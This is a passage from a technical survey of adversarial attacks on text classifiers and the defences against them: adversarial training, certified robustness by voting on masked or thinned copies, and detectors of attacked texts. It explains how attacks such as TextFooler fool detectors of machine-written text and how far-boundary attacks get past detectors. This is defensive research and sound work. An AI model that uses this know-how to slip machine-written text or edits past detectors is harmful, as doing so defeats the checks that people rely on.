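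Adversarial training worked less well when the examples were fixed in advance. When Meng and colleagues trained a classifier on one pre-made adversarial example for each AG News training text, TextFooler still succeeded 59.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% when they generated new attacks during training. Yet TextFooler replaced fewer words against the classifier trained on fixed examples (22.6%) than against the ordinary one (25.7%), as did the other three attacks. This is probably because the training protected the texts that had needed the most changes, so easier texts made up more of the successful attacks. The average number of changed words can therefore fall even as a classifier becomes more robust, so it needs to be reported with the success rate.

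### Detectors of machine-written text

Much of the recent work on this kind of training concerns programs that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. People call these programs detectors, but in this report they are victim classifiers, because the attacker edits a machine-written text until the program classifies it as human-written.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, trained such a classifier together with an attacker, in a system called GREATER. The attacker uses a separate open model to find the important tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces them one by one until the classifier gives the wrong answer. It may replace at most 30% of the tokens. It then tries restoring each original token and keeps only the replacements without which the attack fails. The classifier trains on the results, and both update at every step, so the attacks get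 harder as the classifier improves.

The table compares attack success rates for GREATER, three other defences and the same classifier without adversarial training. "Mixed edits" combine look-alike letters, invisible formatting characters and switched capitals.

| Defence | Mixed edits | Paraphrasing | TextFooler | GREATER's own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 70.6% | 72.3% | 96.6% |
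| Training on mixed edits | 4.6% | 54.7% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| RADAR (training against a paraphraser) | 18.8% | 2.1% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| CERT-ED (random deletion of words) | 16.7% | 32.1% | 11.1% | 62.2% |
| GREATER | 8.9% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 46.1% |

The two specialized methods each outperformed GREATER on the type of attack they specialize in. Training on mixed edits barely helped against TextFooler, while GREATER performed well against every attack in the table except its own.

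Li and colleagues also gradually increased the strength of eight attacks and report that the success rate against GREATER stayed close to zero, except with mixed edits, where the classifier trained on them did better. "Close to zero" slightly understates the success rates in the main results, which were 6.1% for TextFooler and 8.9% for mixed edits. The eight attacks did not include GREATER's own attacker.

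These tests measure attack strength in different ways. For mixed edits it is the number of characters changed, and for paraphrasing it is how far the text moves from the original on an automatic similarity score. For TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and A2T (an attack designed for use in training), it is the maximum number of queries. Results for these four therefore show the effect of a longer search, which may not change more words. The texts averaged 623 tokens, and TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words. With a low limit, it can run out of queries before changing anything.

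Li and colleagues also varied the attacker's effort during training, again by limiting its queries. Paraphrasing succeeded 10.8% of the time after training against the weakest attacker and 3.5% after training against the strongest. Letting the attacker keep learning mattered even more. When they instead trained the classifier on fixed attacked texts, paraphrasing still succeeded 34.1% of the time after six rounds. Together with Meng and colleagues' result, this is fairly good evidence that attacks should change as the classifier learns.

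Other results suggest that protection against one kind of edit often fails to carry over to another. *Navigating the Shadows* (2024) trained a classifier on eleven kinds of edit and tested it on a twelfth. When the twelfth was an attack that used a language model to rewrite whole sentences, the attack's success rate fell from about 76% to 9.8%. When it was a related attack that replaced single words, the rate fell only from about 47% to 43.5%.

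Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, found the opposite order. They trained a classifier on edited texts of many kinds and set its threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. Before this training, the classifier caught 94.3% of unedited machine texts. Afterwards, it caught 59.3% of texts with mixed character edits, 53.3% with mixed word edits and 48.8% with mixed sentence edits.

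Their alternative first converts each text to a standard form, then gives the classifier several measures of how much the text changed, including edit distance. It caught 91.2%, 88.7% and 82.6% of the same three groups. Giving a classifier direct measures of how heavily a text seems to have been edited is promising, but these results are uncertain because the test set held only about 109 human texts, so a 1% false positive rate means roughly one wrongly flagged text. The attackers also didn't try to keep the measured change small, which Teja and colleagues leave for future work.

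### Training at one level and testing at another

None of these experiments trains a classifier at one edit budget and tests it at several others, and no published experiment seems to do so. Xu and colleagues trained on one-word changes but did not control how many words the later attacks changed. Meng and colleagues trained with a limit of 40% but did not compare it with a lower limit.

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) varied the attacker's search budget, which is the nearest equivalent to varying the number of words changed. The budget was 1,000 in training and 2,000 in testing. With even larger budgets, random search and TextFooler stopped improving, but attacks with better search methods continued to fool the classifier more often, especially on long IMDB reviews. A defence can therefore seem to withstand a stronger attacker when the attack's search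 method is just unable to make use of a larger budget.

There is also little evidence about how newer classifiers perform at different levels of editing. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic edits to a text's form, such as synonym swaps and added distractor sentences, "barely move" Jev, a recent model that gives a confidence with each decision. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a fixed set of edits had a limited effect on the confidence of a DistilBERT spam filter for text messages, but that evidence comes from a few example messages, and the edits did not adapt to the filter. Liang and colleagues' attack did adapt to its target, and it fooled the language model Qwen2.5 on most Yahoo texts with very light edits.

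## How many edits a classifier can be proved to withstand

Training on attacked texts gives no guarantee, because an attacker may find edits that the training missed. Other defences classify many random fragments of a text and take a vote. This works best when the attacker has changed few words. Some versions also let a defender prove a certified radius for each text, meaning a number of edits up to which the classification cannot change.

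### Voting on fragments of a text

In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) propose Sample Shielding, a defence that relies on attackers changing as little as they can, which leaves most of the original text intact. It draws 100 random samples from an incoming text, each with 30% of its words. The usual classifier labels every sample, and the most common label becomes the label for the whole text.

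Suppose that a text has n words, that an attacker has edited d of them, and that each copy keeps k words chosen at random. The chance that a copy contains none of the edited words is

C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom counts all possible copies, and the top counts those made only of unedited words. For a text of 40 words, the chances are:

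| Words edited | Copies keep 4 words | Copies keep 12 words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 48% |
| 5 | 57% | 15% |
| 12 | 22% | 0.5% |

Sample Shielding keeps 30% of the words, as in the right-hand column, so five edits leave only 15% of the copies with no edited words. The vote can still be correct because a copy with one or two edited words often gets the correct label. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the edited text is barely misclassified and tends to need nearly all of its edits to stay misclassified.

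Rusert and Srinivasan first tested attackers who did not know about the shield. They then gave attackers an exact copy of the website's classifier, including the shield. The attackers edited each text until it fooled the copy, then sent it to the website once. The table shows how often a BERT classifier was still right.

| | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack |
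|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1.0% | 3.7% | 18.7% | 22.5% |
| Shield, attacker unaware | 74.4% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 72.0% |
| Shield known: attacker's own copy | 18% | 31% | 48% | 38% |
| Shield known: the website | 80% | 80% | 81% | 82% |

The last two rows come from only 100 texts per dataset, with 30 samples per vote. They differ so much because the website draws new samples. The attacker stops as soon as one vote is wrong, which is partly luck, and the next vote is usually right again. An attacker could keep editing until several votes in a row were wrong, but none of the tested attacks did this. The 80% therefore applies only to attackers who stop early, and the shield's performance against a more persistent attacker is closer to the 18%.

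Rusert and Srinivasan expect attackers to respond by changing more words, which they think will damage the text's meaning. That risk would do little to deter a spammer who adds words below the sales pitch, because the pitch stays the same.

### From a vote to a proof

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar vote to prove how many edits a classifier can withstand. Its method, RanMASK, replaces a fixed share of the words with a blank symbol and trains the classifier on texts with the same share blanked out.

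In the earlier example of a 40-word text, each copy keeps four words. If an attacker replaces five words, 57% of the possible copies contain none of the replacements. Those copies are identical to copies of the original text, so the classifier gives them the same labels as before. The attacker can affect only the other 43%. If 98% of all copies had the right label before the attack, at least 55% still have it afterwards, which is a majority, so the answer cannot change. With six edits, the attacker can affect 49% of the copies, so only 49% are guaranteed to keep the right label, which is less than a majority. The certified radius of this text is therefore 5.

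In general, if p is the share of copies with the right label, the answer is safe from d edits when

p − [1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)] > 1/2.

The proof holds whichever words the attacker changes and whatever replaces them, including synonyms, typos and nonsense. The closer the vote, the fewer edits the proof covers. With 80% of the copies classified correctly, this text is safe from up to three edits, and even a unanimous vote would raise that to only six.

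The same arithmetic nearly rules out proofs against heavy attacks. If an attacker edits a share e of the words in a long text, a copy that keeps k random words has a probability of about (1 − e)^k of containing no edited words. That probability stays above one half only if the copy keeps at most six words when 10% of the text is edited, or one word when 30% is edited. This kind of proof can therefore cover a heavy attack only if the classifier can recognise the category from a few random words.

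A long text has too many possible copies to classify them all, so Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to estimate p. They then put a cautious lower estimate of p into the formula, which gives each certificate 95% confidence.

Their certificates also depend on an approximation. The attacker can only take away correct votes, so Zeng and colleagues multiply the term in square brackets by β, the share of the affected copies that had the right label before the attack. They measured β for randomly chosen words, found it almost equal to p, and used p in its place. The approximation may not hold in a real attack, because attackers don't choose words at random.

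Suppose a 40-word review depends heavily on the word "love". Each copy keeps four of the words, so 10% of copies contain "love", and the classifier labels all of these positive. It also labels 55% of the other copies positive, so p is 59.5%. With p in place of β, the formula guarantees that 53.6% of the votes stay positive after one edit, and it certifies the review. But if an attacker misspells "love" and those copies turn negative, only 49.5% of the votes are positive and the answer flips. Setting β to 1 avoids this problem but gives somewhat smaller radii when the vote is close.

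### What the proof costs in accuracy

Hiding more words increases the possible radius but leaves the classifier fewer words to read. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) compares RanMASK's results on AG News with those of its own method, in which a language model fills in the hidden words before the classifier sees the text. The table adds Zeng and colleagues' results for the short film reviews in SST-2. It gives the accuracy on unedited texts, with the published median radius in brackets. At least half of the texts have that radius or a larger one.

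| Words hidden | RanMASK, AG News | MaskPure, AG News | RanMASK, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% (1) | 96.2% (1) | 91.2% (1) |
| 50% | 95.7% (1) | 95.4% (1) | 89.3% (1) |
| 60% | 95.7% (2) | 94.0% (2) | 84.3% (1) |
| 70% | 94.5% (2) | 93.1% (2) | 83.3% (2) |
| 80% | 92.0% (3) | – | 81.4% (2) |
| 90% | 91.1% (5) | – | 49.6% (none) |
| 95% | 85.8% (5) | – | – |

On AG News, raising the share of words RanMASK hides from 40% to 90% lowers accuracy by about five points. Raising it to 95% lowers accuracy by another five and does not increase the number of edits that can be certified. At 95%, each copy of a 40-word text keeps only two words, which could in principle certify up to 11 edits, but the votes across copies become too close. Accuracy drops at lower masking rates on film reviews, where one or two words decide the label, and at 90% the classifier does no better than chance.

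RanMASK's published radii are probably one too high. When RanMASK hides 40% of the words, each word stays visible in 60% of the copies, so one edit could change a majority of the votes and robustness to it can't be proved. But the table gives a radius of 1. Zeng and colleagues' procedure raises the number of edits until the check fails, and returns that number instead of the last one that passed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG News in *CERT-ED* and got medians of 2, 4 and 4 at the three highest masking rates, where the table has 3, 5 and 5. RanMASK's reported result of five words on AG News should therefore probably be four.

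### Covering insertions and deletions

RanMASK's proof covers only attacks that replace words. If an attacker inserts a word, every masked copy of the text is one position longer, even when the new word is masked, so none matches a masked copy of the original.

CERT-ED, the method of Huang and colleagues, deletes each word with probability p_del and closes the gaps, instead of blanking words out. If an attacker inserts a word and CERT-ED happens to delete it, the remaining text could equally have come from the original. The proof therefore covers any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements.

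Replacements are the hardest of these edits to withstand. If an attacker replaces r words, a copy loses all of the replacements with probability p_del^r, so the attacker can turn at most 1 − p_del^r of the votes. Each turned vote can take one from the leading label and give one to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by at most 2(1 − p_del^r). Let μ_y be a cautious low estimate of the leader's share of the votes, and μ_y′ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. The leader stays ahead as long as μ_y − μ_y′ is larger than that loss. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

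r = ⌊log_{p_del} ((2 + μ_y′ − μ_y) / 2)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a perfectly confident vote, μ_y is 1 and μ_y′ is 0, so p_del^r has to be at least one half. At a deletion rate of 90%, 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, so the radius cannot exceed 6. The ceiling is 3 at a rate of 80% and 13 at 95%. A vote of 90% to 10% lowers the radius at the middle rate from 6 to 4.

Huang and colleagues tested three deletion rates on five collections of text. The table shows the rate they highlight for each collection, with the accuracy on unedited texts.

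| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Ceiling | Median radius | Ordinary accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 3 | 2 | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 90% | 6 | 2 | 93.5% | 88.3% |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 6 | 6 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 | 6 | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 13 | 8 | 94.2% | 92.1% |

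The maximum number of edits that can be certified depends on the deletion rate, not the length of the text. A longer text helps only if its category is still recognizable after most of the words are deleted. The film reviews and the emails are about equally long, but the votes are far more one-sided for the emails because the clues to spam are spread through the message. The median radii range from 0.9% of the average text's length for IMDB to 5.3% for AG News. Even attacks usually considered light exceed these radii. BERT-Attack, for example, changed about nine words in an average IMDB review.

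The spam classifier tolerates higher deletion rates than the others. At a rate of 95%, the median radius for the emails is 10 and accuracy is still 97.8%. At 99%, which leaves only about two words in an average copy, the radius is 25 and accuracy is 84.2%. At that same rate, the radius on IMDB is 6 with 68.0% accuracy, and accuracy on AG News falls to the level of random guessing among four categories.

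Some of the loss on reviews is unavoidable, and a large radius is partly a defect in a sentiment classifier, because a single edit can change the correct label. In the invented restaurant review from earlier, replacing "gladly" with "never" does this. A classifier that labels the original correctly and provably keeps that label after any one edit must therefore get the edited version wrong.

A spam filter also sees only the message it receives and not the original, so it has to apply the proof in reverse. For an attacker who can only add words, Huang and colleagues' formula then becomes

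r = ⌊log_{p_del} (1 + μ_y′ − μ_y)⌋.

At a deletion rate of 90% and a vote of 95% to 5%, the guarantee covers up to 21 added words, compared with 5 edits of any kind. If a message passes as legitimate on such a vote, it can't be a message the filter would have blocked with 21 or fewer words added. Spam with that few added words can still get through, but only on a closer vote, and the filter could hold back messages with close votes.

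An earlier method, *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), also offers separate certificates for synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion. It measures each edit by how far it moves words and how much it changes their numerical vectors. Huang and colleagues converted these measurements into numbers of edits and found that the insertion and deletion certificates guarantee nothing for texts of more than two words.

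Deleting one word can move many others. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 40-word text that fills the classifier's whole input, the other 39 words each move up one place and the empty slot moves 39 places to the end, for a total of 78 places. Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most 40, so it can't cover this deletion. It might cover a deletion near the end of the text, but an attacker can choose where to delete.

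### What happens beyond the radius

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) points out that failing to certify an input does not show that it is vulnerable. The proof allows for a worst case that real edits rarely cause, in which every copy with even one edited word switches to the wrong label.

Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each collection. The table shows accuracy under attack, first for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and then for CERT-ED with a deletion rate of 90%. BAE-I is a version of BAE that inserts words.

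| Texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | BAE-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 22.1% → 56.1% | 29.0% → 54.4% | 43.5% → 56.9% | 58.5% → 78.1% |
| IMDB | 8.0% → 54.0% | 9.2% → 55.3% | 30.0% → 49.9% | 28.1% → 71.1% |
| Spam emails | 36.2% → 95.5% | 54.6% → 94.7% | 80.2% → 94.3% | 94.8% → 94.9% |
| SatNews | 50.7% → 83.5% | 51.3% → 83.3% | 61.4% → 81.8% | 58.6% → 91.7% |

CERT-ED's median certified radius on IMDB is only 2 edits, yet it still labelled more than half of the reviews correctly after TextFooler's attack. The attacks barely reduced its accuracy on spam.

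Some of this protection comes from CERT-ED's slowness. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. Every query to CERT-ED meant classifying 100 fragments, so an average TextFooler attack on an IMDB review took 173 seconds instead of 12, and an average BAE-I attack took 461 instead of 268. Every CLARE attack on SatNews ran out of time, so CERT-ED's 93.2% accuracy there is no evidence of robustness. An attacker with more time or faster hardware would succeed more often than the table shows.

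Edits aimed at a different classifier do less harm. Huang and colleagues also gave CERT-ED the texts that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary classifier, and CERT-ED correctly labelled 78.6% of the IMDB reviews and 89.7% of the AG News items. TextFooler had stopped editing each text as soon as it fooled the ordinary classifier, so too few edits probably survived the thinning to change the vote.

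Another part of the measured protection comes from what the attacker is allowed to see. In its tests under attack, MaskPure makes 11 copies of each text, hides 30% of the words in each copy, fills the gaps and classifies the results. Each original word remains in 70% of the copies, so the counting proof does not cover even one edit. But when TextFooler attacked AG News items, MaskPure classified 84.0% correctly, compared with 16.5% for BERT without a defence.

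Gietz and Kalita got that 84.0% by showing the attacker only the winning label, which gives TextFooler almost nothing to rank words by. Accuracy under attack was 69.3% when they showed the share of votes for each label and 53.5% when they showed the averaged probabilities. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect with RanMASK, which was right on 55.1% of AG News items when it counted votes and 42.7% when it averaged scores. Attacks designed to work from the label alone, such as PivotAttack, would be a fairer test of both methods.

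### Certificates since late 2025

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the vote to large language models that a defender can reach only by sending queries. Its certificates cover word replacements but not insertions or deletions. CluCERT first uses a language model to keep only the most important words of a text. It then makes 1,000 copies with some words replaced by synonyms, discards those whose meaning differs from that of the main group, and takes a vote among the others.

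With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius was 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts. These averages are not directly comparable with the medians above.

CluCERT's radii are better treated as estimates than as proofs, for three reasons. Wang and colleagues count edits in the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where a single edit could change which words the language model keeps. They also replace an unknown quantity with the vote share, much as RanMASK does, and say that this assumes independence. Finally, the proof requires two copies to be identical whenever the edited words are hidden. If the program looks up synonyms of the hidden word itself, as the paper's example suggests, the attacker's word still influences the copy.

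*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a page to push it into the top results. It reports certificates for more than 20% of the candidates in the top ten, against changes to up to 30% of the content. That would be a heavy attack by most standards, but the guarantee concerns the order of search results. For a classifier that needs a majority of the votes, the counting proof cannot cover changes to 30% of the words unless each masked copy keeps only one word.

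*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers attackers who change both text and a numerical input at once. Its certificate combines a limit on the number of changed text tokens with a limit on the change to the numerical input.

Certificates usually require thousands of runs of the classifier for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues' method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a check that needs one run and is tuned on a sample of ordinary inputs. The check can cover whatever edits the underlying certificate covers, including insertions or deletions. On images, 56% of inputs passed the check with one run each, while 70% passed the full certificate with 1,950 runs each. Choosing the label took another 50 runs in both cases.

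In exchange, the guarantee holds only on average across all future inputs. No more than a chosen share of them (5% in that test) will pass the check after an attacker has flipped the answer. The guarantee does not limit that share within any particular category of input. If 5% of a mail service's messages are spam, all of the spam could pass the check and the guarantee would still hold.

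## Detectors that look for an unsure classifier

The defences described so far try to keep the classifier's answer correct. Many attack detectors instead look for low confidence, because most attacks stop as soon as the answer changes, when the classifier's confidence in the new answer is still low.

### Just past the boundary

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive with 97% confidence. A greedy attack replaces one word at a time, and the classifier's confidence in that label drops to 88%, 70% and then 46%. The classifier then labels the review negative with 54% confidence, and the attack stops. Unless the last replacement has an unusually large effect, the edited text ends up close to the decision boundary, where the two most likely categories have equal probabilities.

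*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a news classifier. The classifier put an item about a video game awards show in the right category with 93% confidence. After an attack replaced "Video" with "tv", it chose a wrong category with 57% confidence.

The simplest detector of this kind uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the category that the classifier chooses. The defender picks a threshold, such as the level that 10% of unedited texts fall below, and flags every text under it. In Yin and colleagues' tests with that threshold, MSP caught 95.2% of TextFooler's adversarial examples on AG News and 64.0% on the short film reviews in SST-2.

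### Distance from the training texts

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduces robust density estimation (RDE), which uses BERT's text vectors instead of the classifier's confidence. BERT turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers, and a final layer computes the category from that vector. RDE compresses the vectors of up to 8,000 training texts to 100 numbers each, keeping the directions in which they vary most. For each category, it fits a bell-shaped distribution with centre μ and spread Σ. Because a few outlying texts could distort the fit, RDE uses only the most tightly packed subset, slightly more than half of the texts.

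A new text with the compressed vector z is suspicious if it lies far from the centre of the category that the classifier chose. The score depends mainly on the squared distance

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

which counts a step more heavily in directions where the training texts vary little. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, replace this distance with a measure that doesn't assume a bell shape. They cut the space in two at random, 10,000 times, and average the share of the category's training texts that fall on the new text's side.

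Yoo and colleagues tested 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, and RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of them. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 96.6% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews and 66.1% with the much shorter SST-2 reviews.

RDE doesn't use the classifier's confidence, but it measures something closely related. A text classified with low confidence tends to lie between the clouds, far from the centre of either. Yin and colleagues found that the gap between the two highest probabilities was small for the attacks RDE caught and large for those it missed. MSP caught more attacks than RDE in 9 of their 16 comparisons on BERT, using a single number that the classifier already computes.

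Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, explicitly rely on attacked texts lying close to the classifier's decision boundary. They compute one fixed disturbance to the classifier's input vectors that pushes most texts towards the same answer. Their detector adds a weakened version of it to each incoming text and flags the text if the answer changes. Against TextFooler on AG News, its accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 85.0% for RDE. An attacked text further from the boundary would be more likely to keep its answer and avoid being flagged, but they tested only standard attacks.

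### Letting the attack run on

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) considers attackers who cannot query the real classifier and test their edits on a stand-in. These attackers have good reason to keep editing after the stand-in's label changes, because a text that barely fools the stand-in may not fool the real classifier.

Yoo and colleagues tested their own detector, RDE, by letting TextFooler and PWWS keep changing IMDB reviews until the classifier was more than 90% sure of the wrong answer. RDE's AUC fell by 2.8 to 5.7 points but stayed at 92 or above. Briefly retraining the classifier on 80 ordinary adversarial examples made it less sure of its answers on such texts and recovered part of the loss.

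Yin and colleagues ran a much broader test. They define far-boundary examples with one extra condition on the edited text x*:

p(f(x*) | x*) ≥ ε,

where f(x*) is the wrong answer and ε the required confidence. They set ε to 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG News. They set it to 0.7 for SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks were TextFooler, BAE, TextBugger and a typo attack called Pruthi.

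The table shows the percentage of TextFooler's adversarial examples against BERT that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%. The first number is for attacks that stopped as soon as BERT's prediction changed, and the second is for far-boundary examples. DIST, a baseline from Yin and colleagues, compares a text's distance from the nearest training texts in the predicted category with its distance from the nearest ones in other categories. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and measures how far the classifier's confidence drops.

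| Detector | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.0 → 31.2 | 73.9 → 66.0 | 95.2 → 82.0 | 56.7 → 26.8 |
| RDE | 62.9 → 31.9 | 72.0 → 31.5 | 96.0 → 71.9 | 46.3 → 43.1 |
| DIST | 64.0 → 20.7 | 73.8 → 54.8 | 94.5 → 66.6 | 37.2 → 27.2 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 → 41.9 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 76.1 → 83.3 | 40.2 → 44.1 |
| FGWS | 62.9 → 61.8 | 67.1 → 72.2 | 83.0 → 84.8 | 48.5 → 52.1 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 → 62.0 | 78.7 → 72.8 | 99.2 → 97.5 | 68.9 → 53.6 |

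RDE's detection rate falls by about half on SST-2 and by more than half on Yelp. The Yelp result warrants some caution, because RDE caught only 72.0% of TextFooler's ordinary attacks on Yelp reviews here, compared with 97.9% in Yoo and colleagues' tests. Both teams attacked BERT, and the reason for the gap isn't clear.

MSP looks for low confidence, yet it still catches many far-boundary examples. It can do so only if its threshold is above 90%, which means that the classifier is more than 90% confident on about nine in ten unedited texts. A wrong answer with 91% confidence can therefore still fall below the threshold. An attacker who kept editing until the classifier was 99% confident in the wrong answer would probably get past MSP and RDE more often than the table shows.

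### Worse than guessing?

Yin and colleagues write that existing detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They base this on F1, where RDE scored 45.0 on SST-2 and random guessing scores 50. But guessing reaches 50 only by flagging half of all texts, including half of the unedited ones, while RDE was allowed to flag only 10% of the unedited texts.

A guesser with the same limit flags 10% of the edited texts too. Half of its flags are then right, because the test has equal numbers of both kinds, and its F1 is

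2 × 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.17.

Guessing would score 17 on the paper's scale, far below RDE's 45.0. RDE caught about three times as many attacks as guessing would, and its AUC was 81.5, compared with 50 for guessing. Its AUC was at least 72 in every far-boundary test against BERT. The result closest to guessing was MSP's on SNLI, where it caught 10.2% of the typo attacks.

The choice of measure also explains much of the apparent disagreement between Yin and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues, whose earlier report the Yin team says understated the problem. In AUC, RDE lost between 1.4 and 6.9 points against TextFooler, similar to the earlier losses. But AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can drop by only five points while a defender who has to choose a strict threshold loses half of the detections.

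### Two other kinds of uncertainty

ADDMU, Yin and colleagues' detector, assumes that a classifier can give a high probability even when small changes would easily alter its output. It makes such changes first to the classifier and then to the text.

To disturb the classifier, ADDMU runs it ten times on the same text and switches off a random 20% of its internal units each time. Model uncertainty is the variance of the resulting probabilities,

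MU(x) = (1/C) Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)²,

where C is the number of categories, N the number of runs, pᵢⱼ the probability of category i in run j, and p̄ᵢ its average over the runs. Suppose that five runs on an edited review give "negative" probabilities of 0.99, 0.62, 0.95, 0.71 and 0.98. The variance is about 0.024. An unedited review with probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99 would have a variance of about 0.0001.

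To disturb the text, ADDMU makes 100 copies and masks between 10% and 40% of the words in each at random (25 copies at 10% for SNLI). Data uncertainty is the average probability that the classifier takes away from its original answer y,

DU(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ (1 − p_y(xⱼ)),

where xⱼ is the j-th masked copy. As with voting on fragments, many copies lack the replaced words, so the classifier often returns to the right answer.

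The two measures have different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of ordinary training texts with at least as much uncertainty. It then multiplies the two p-values, as in Fisher's method. Suppose 14% of ordinary texts have at least as much model uncertainty as a new text, and 14% have at least as much data uncertainty. Neither measure alone would flag the text at a false positive rate of 10%. The product of the p-values is 0.0196. If the measures were independent, only 9.7% of ordinary texts would have a product that low, so ADDMU would flag the text. The measures are probably correlated in practice, but the defender can correct for this by using unedited texts to set the threshold.

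Yin and colleagues compared the combination of model and data uncertainty with each measure alone, and the combination had the best or tied-for-best result on most scores. But combining them can also make detection worse. On SNLI, model uncertainty alone caught 60.2% of TextFooler's far-boundary examples, and adding data uncertainty lowered that to 53.6%, probably because masking disrupts short sentence pairs too much.

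Masking improves detection more on longer texts. When Yin and colleagues averaged RDE's score over masked copies, its detection rate on far-boundary examples rose from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp and from 71.9% to 90.8% on AG News, but only from 31.9% to 36.6% on the shorter texts of SST-2.

ADDMU clearly holds up better than RDE, but the claim that far-boundary attacks do not affect it is too strong. On SST-2, its detection rate against TextBugger fell from 73.3% to 50.5%. When the victim classifier on SST-2 was RoBERTa instead of BERT, its rate against TextFooler fell from 78.4% to 54.6%, and plain MSP did about as well, at 55.3%. On AG News with RoBERTa, MSP fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, while ADDMU still detected 88.6% of attacks.

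FGWS also nearly matches ADDMU on TextFooler's far-boundary examples from SST-2 and Yelp. The SST-2 test had only 295 such examples, so differences of a few points mean little. (The paper lists ADDMU at 62.0% on this test in one table and 59.4% in another.) FGWS does much worse against BAE, which chooses words that fit the sentence. On SST-2, FGWS caught 20.4% of BAE's far-boundary examples, compared with 51.4% for ADDMU.

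ADDMU had an advantage in the comparison because Yin and colleagues tuned it on 100 attacked texts from each dataset, while RDE kept its published settings. ADDMU also needs a lot of computation, about 200 runs of the classifier to check one film review, because the model uncertainty is itself an average over ten lightly masked copies.

### When a more confident attack is easier to catch

Perplexity doesn't depend on the victim classifier at all. A language model, here GPT-2, reads the text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The perplexity of a text with n words is

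exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)).

If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Clumsy substitutions raise perplexity, so a detector can flag texts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Perplexity was a weak detector against ordinary attacks and caught only 31.2% of TextFooler's examples on SST-2, but it caught 41.9% of the far-boundary examples. Its detection rate was higher on far-boundary examples in 12 of the 16 comparisons on BERT, and most of the exceptions involved the typo attack. Yoo and colleagues had seen the same pattern on IMDB, where perplexity's AUC rose by 2 to 6 points as RDE's fell.

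This is probably because an attack has to make extra or stranger substitutions to convince the classifier fully. Yoo and colleagues also tested attackers who know exactly how RDE works. These attackers got past RDE, but their texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity, and meanings further from the original. An attacker who evades one kind of detector may therefore be easier for another to catch. However, perplexity caught fewer of the far-boundary examples on SST-2 than FGWS or ADDMU did.

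### Confident does not mean heavily edited

It is unclear whether far-boundary examples are also heavily edited. Yoo and colleagues say that stronger attacks usually change more words, but they give a figure only for queries, which rose from 625 to 786 per text for TextFooler against RoBERTa. Yin and colleagues report queries and success rates in their appendix, but not the average number of words changed.

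| TextFooler against BERT | Success: stops at the flip | Success: runs on | Queries: stops at the flip | Queries: runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.1% | 94.8% | 95 | 108 |
| Yelp | 93.8% | 93.7% | 476 | 496 |
| AG News | 81.4% | 77.4% | 334 | 366 |
| SNLI | 96.7% | 91.4% | 59 | 70 |

The 32 extra queries suggest only slightly heavier editing. TextFooler's original results on AG News amount to roughly 35 queries per changed word, so 32 more would be enough to change about one more word. This is a rough estimate, since the number of substitutes differs from word to word.

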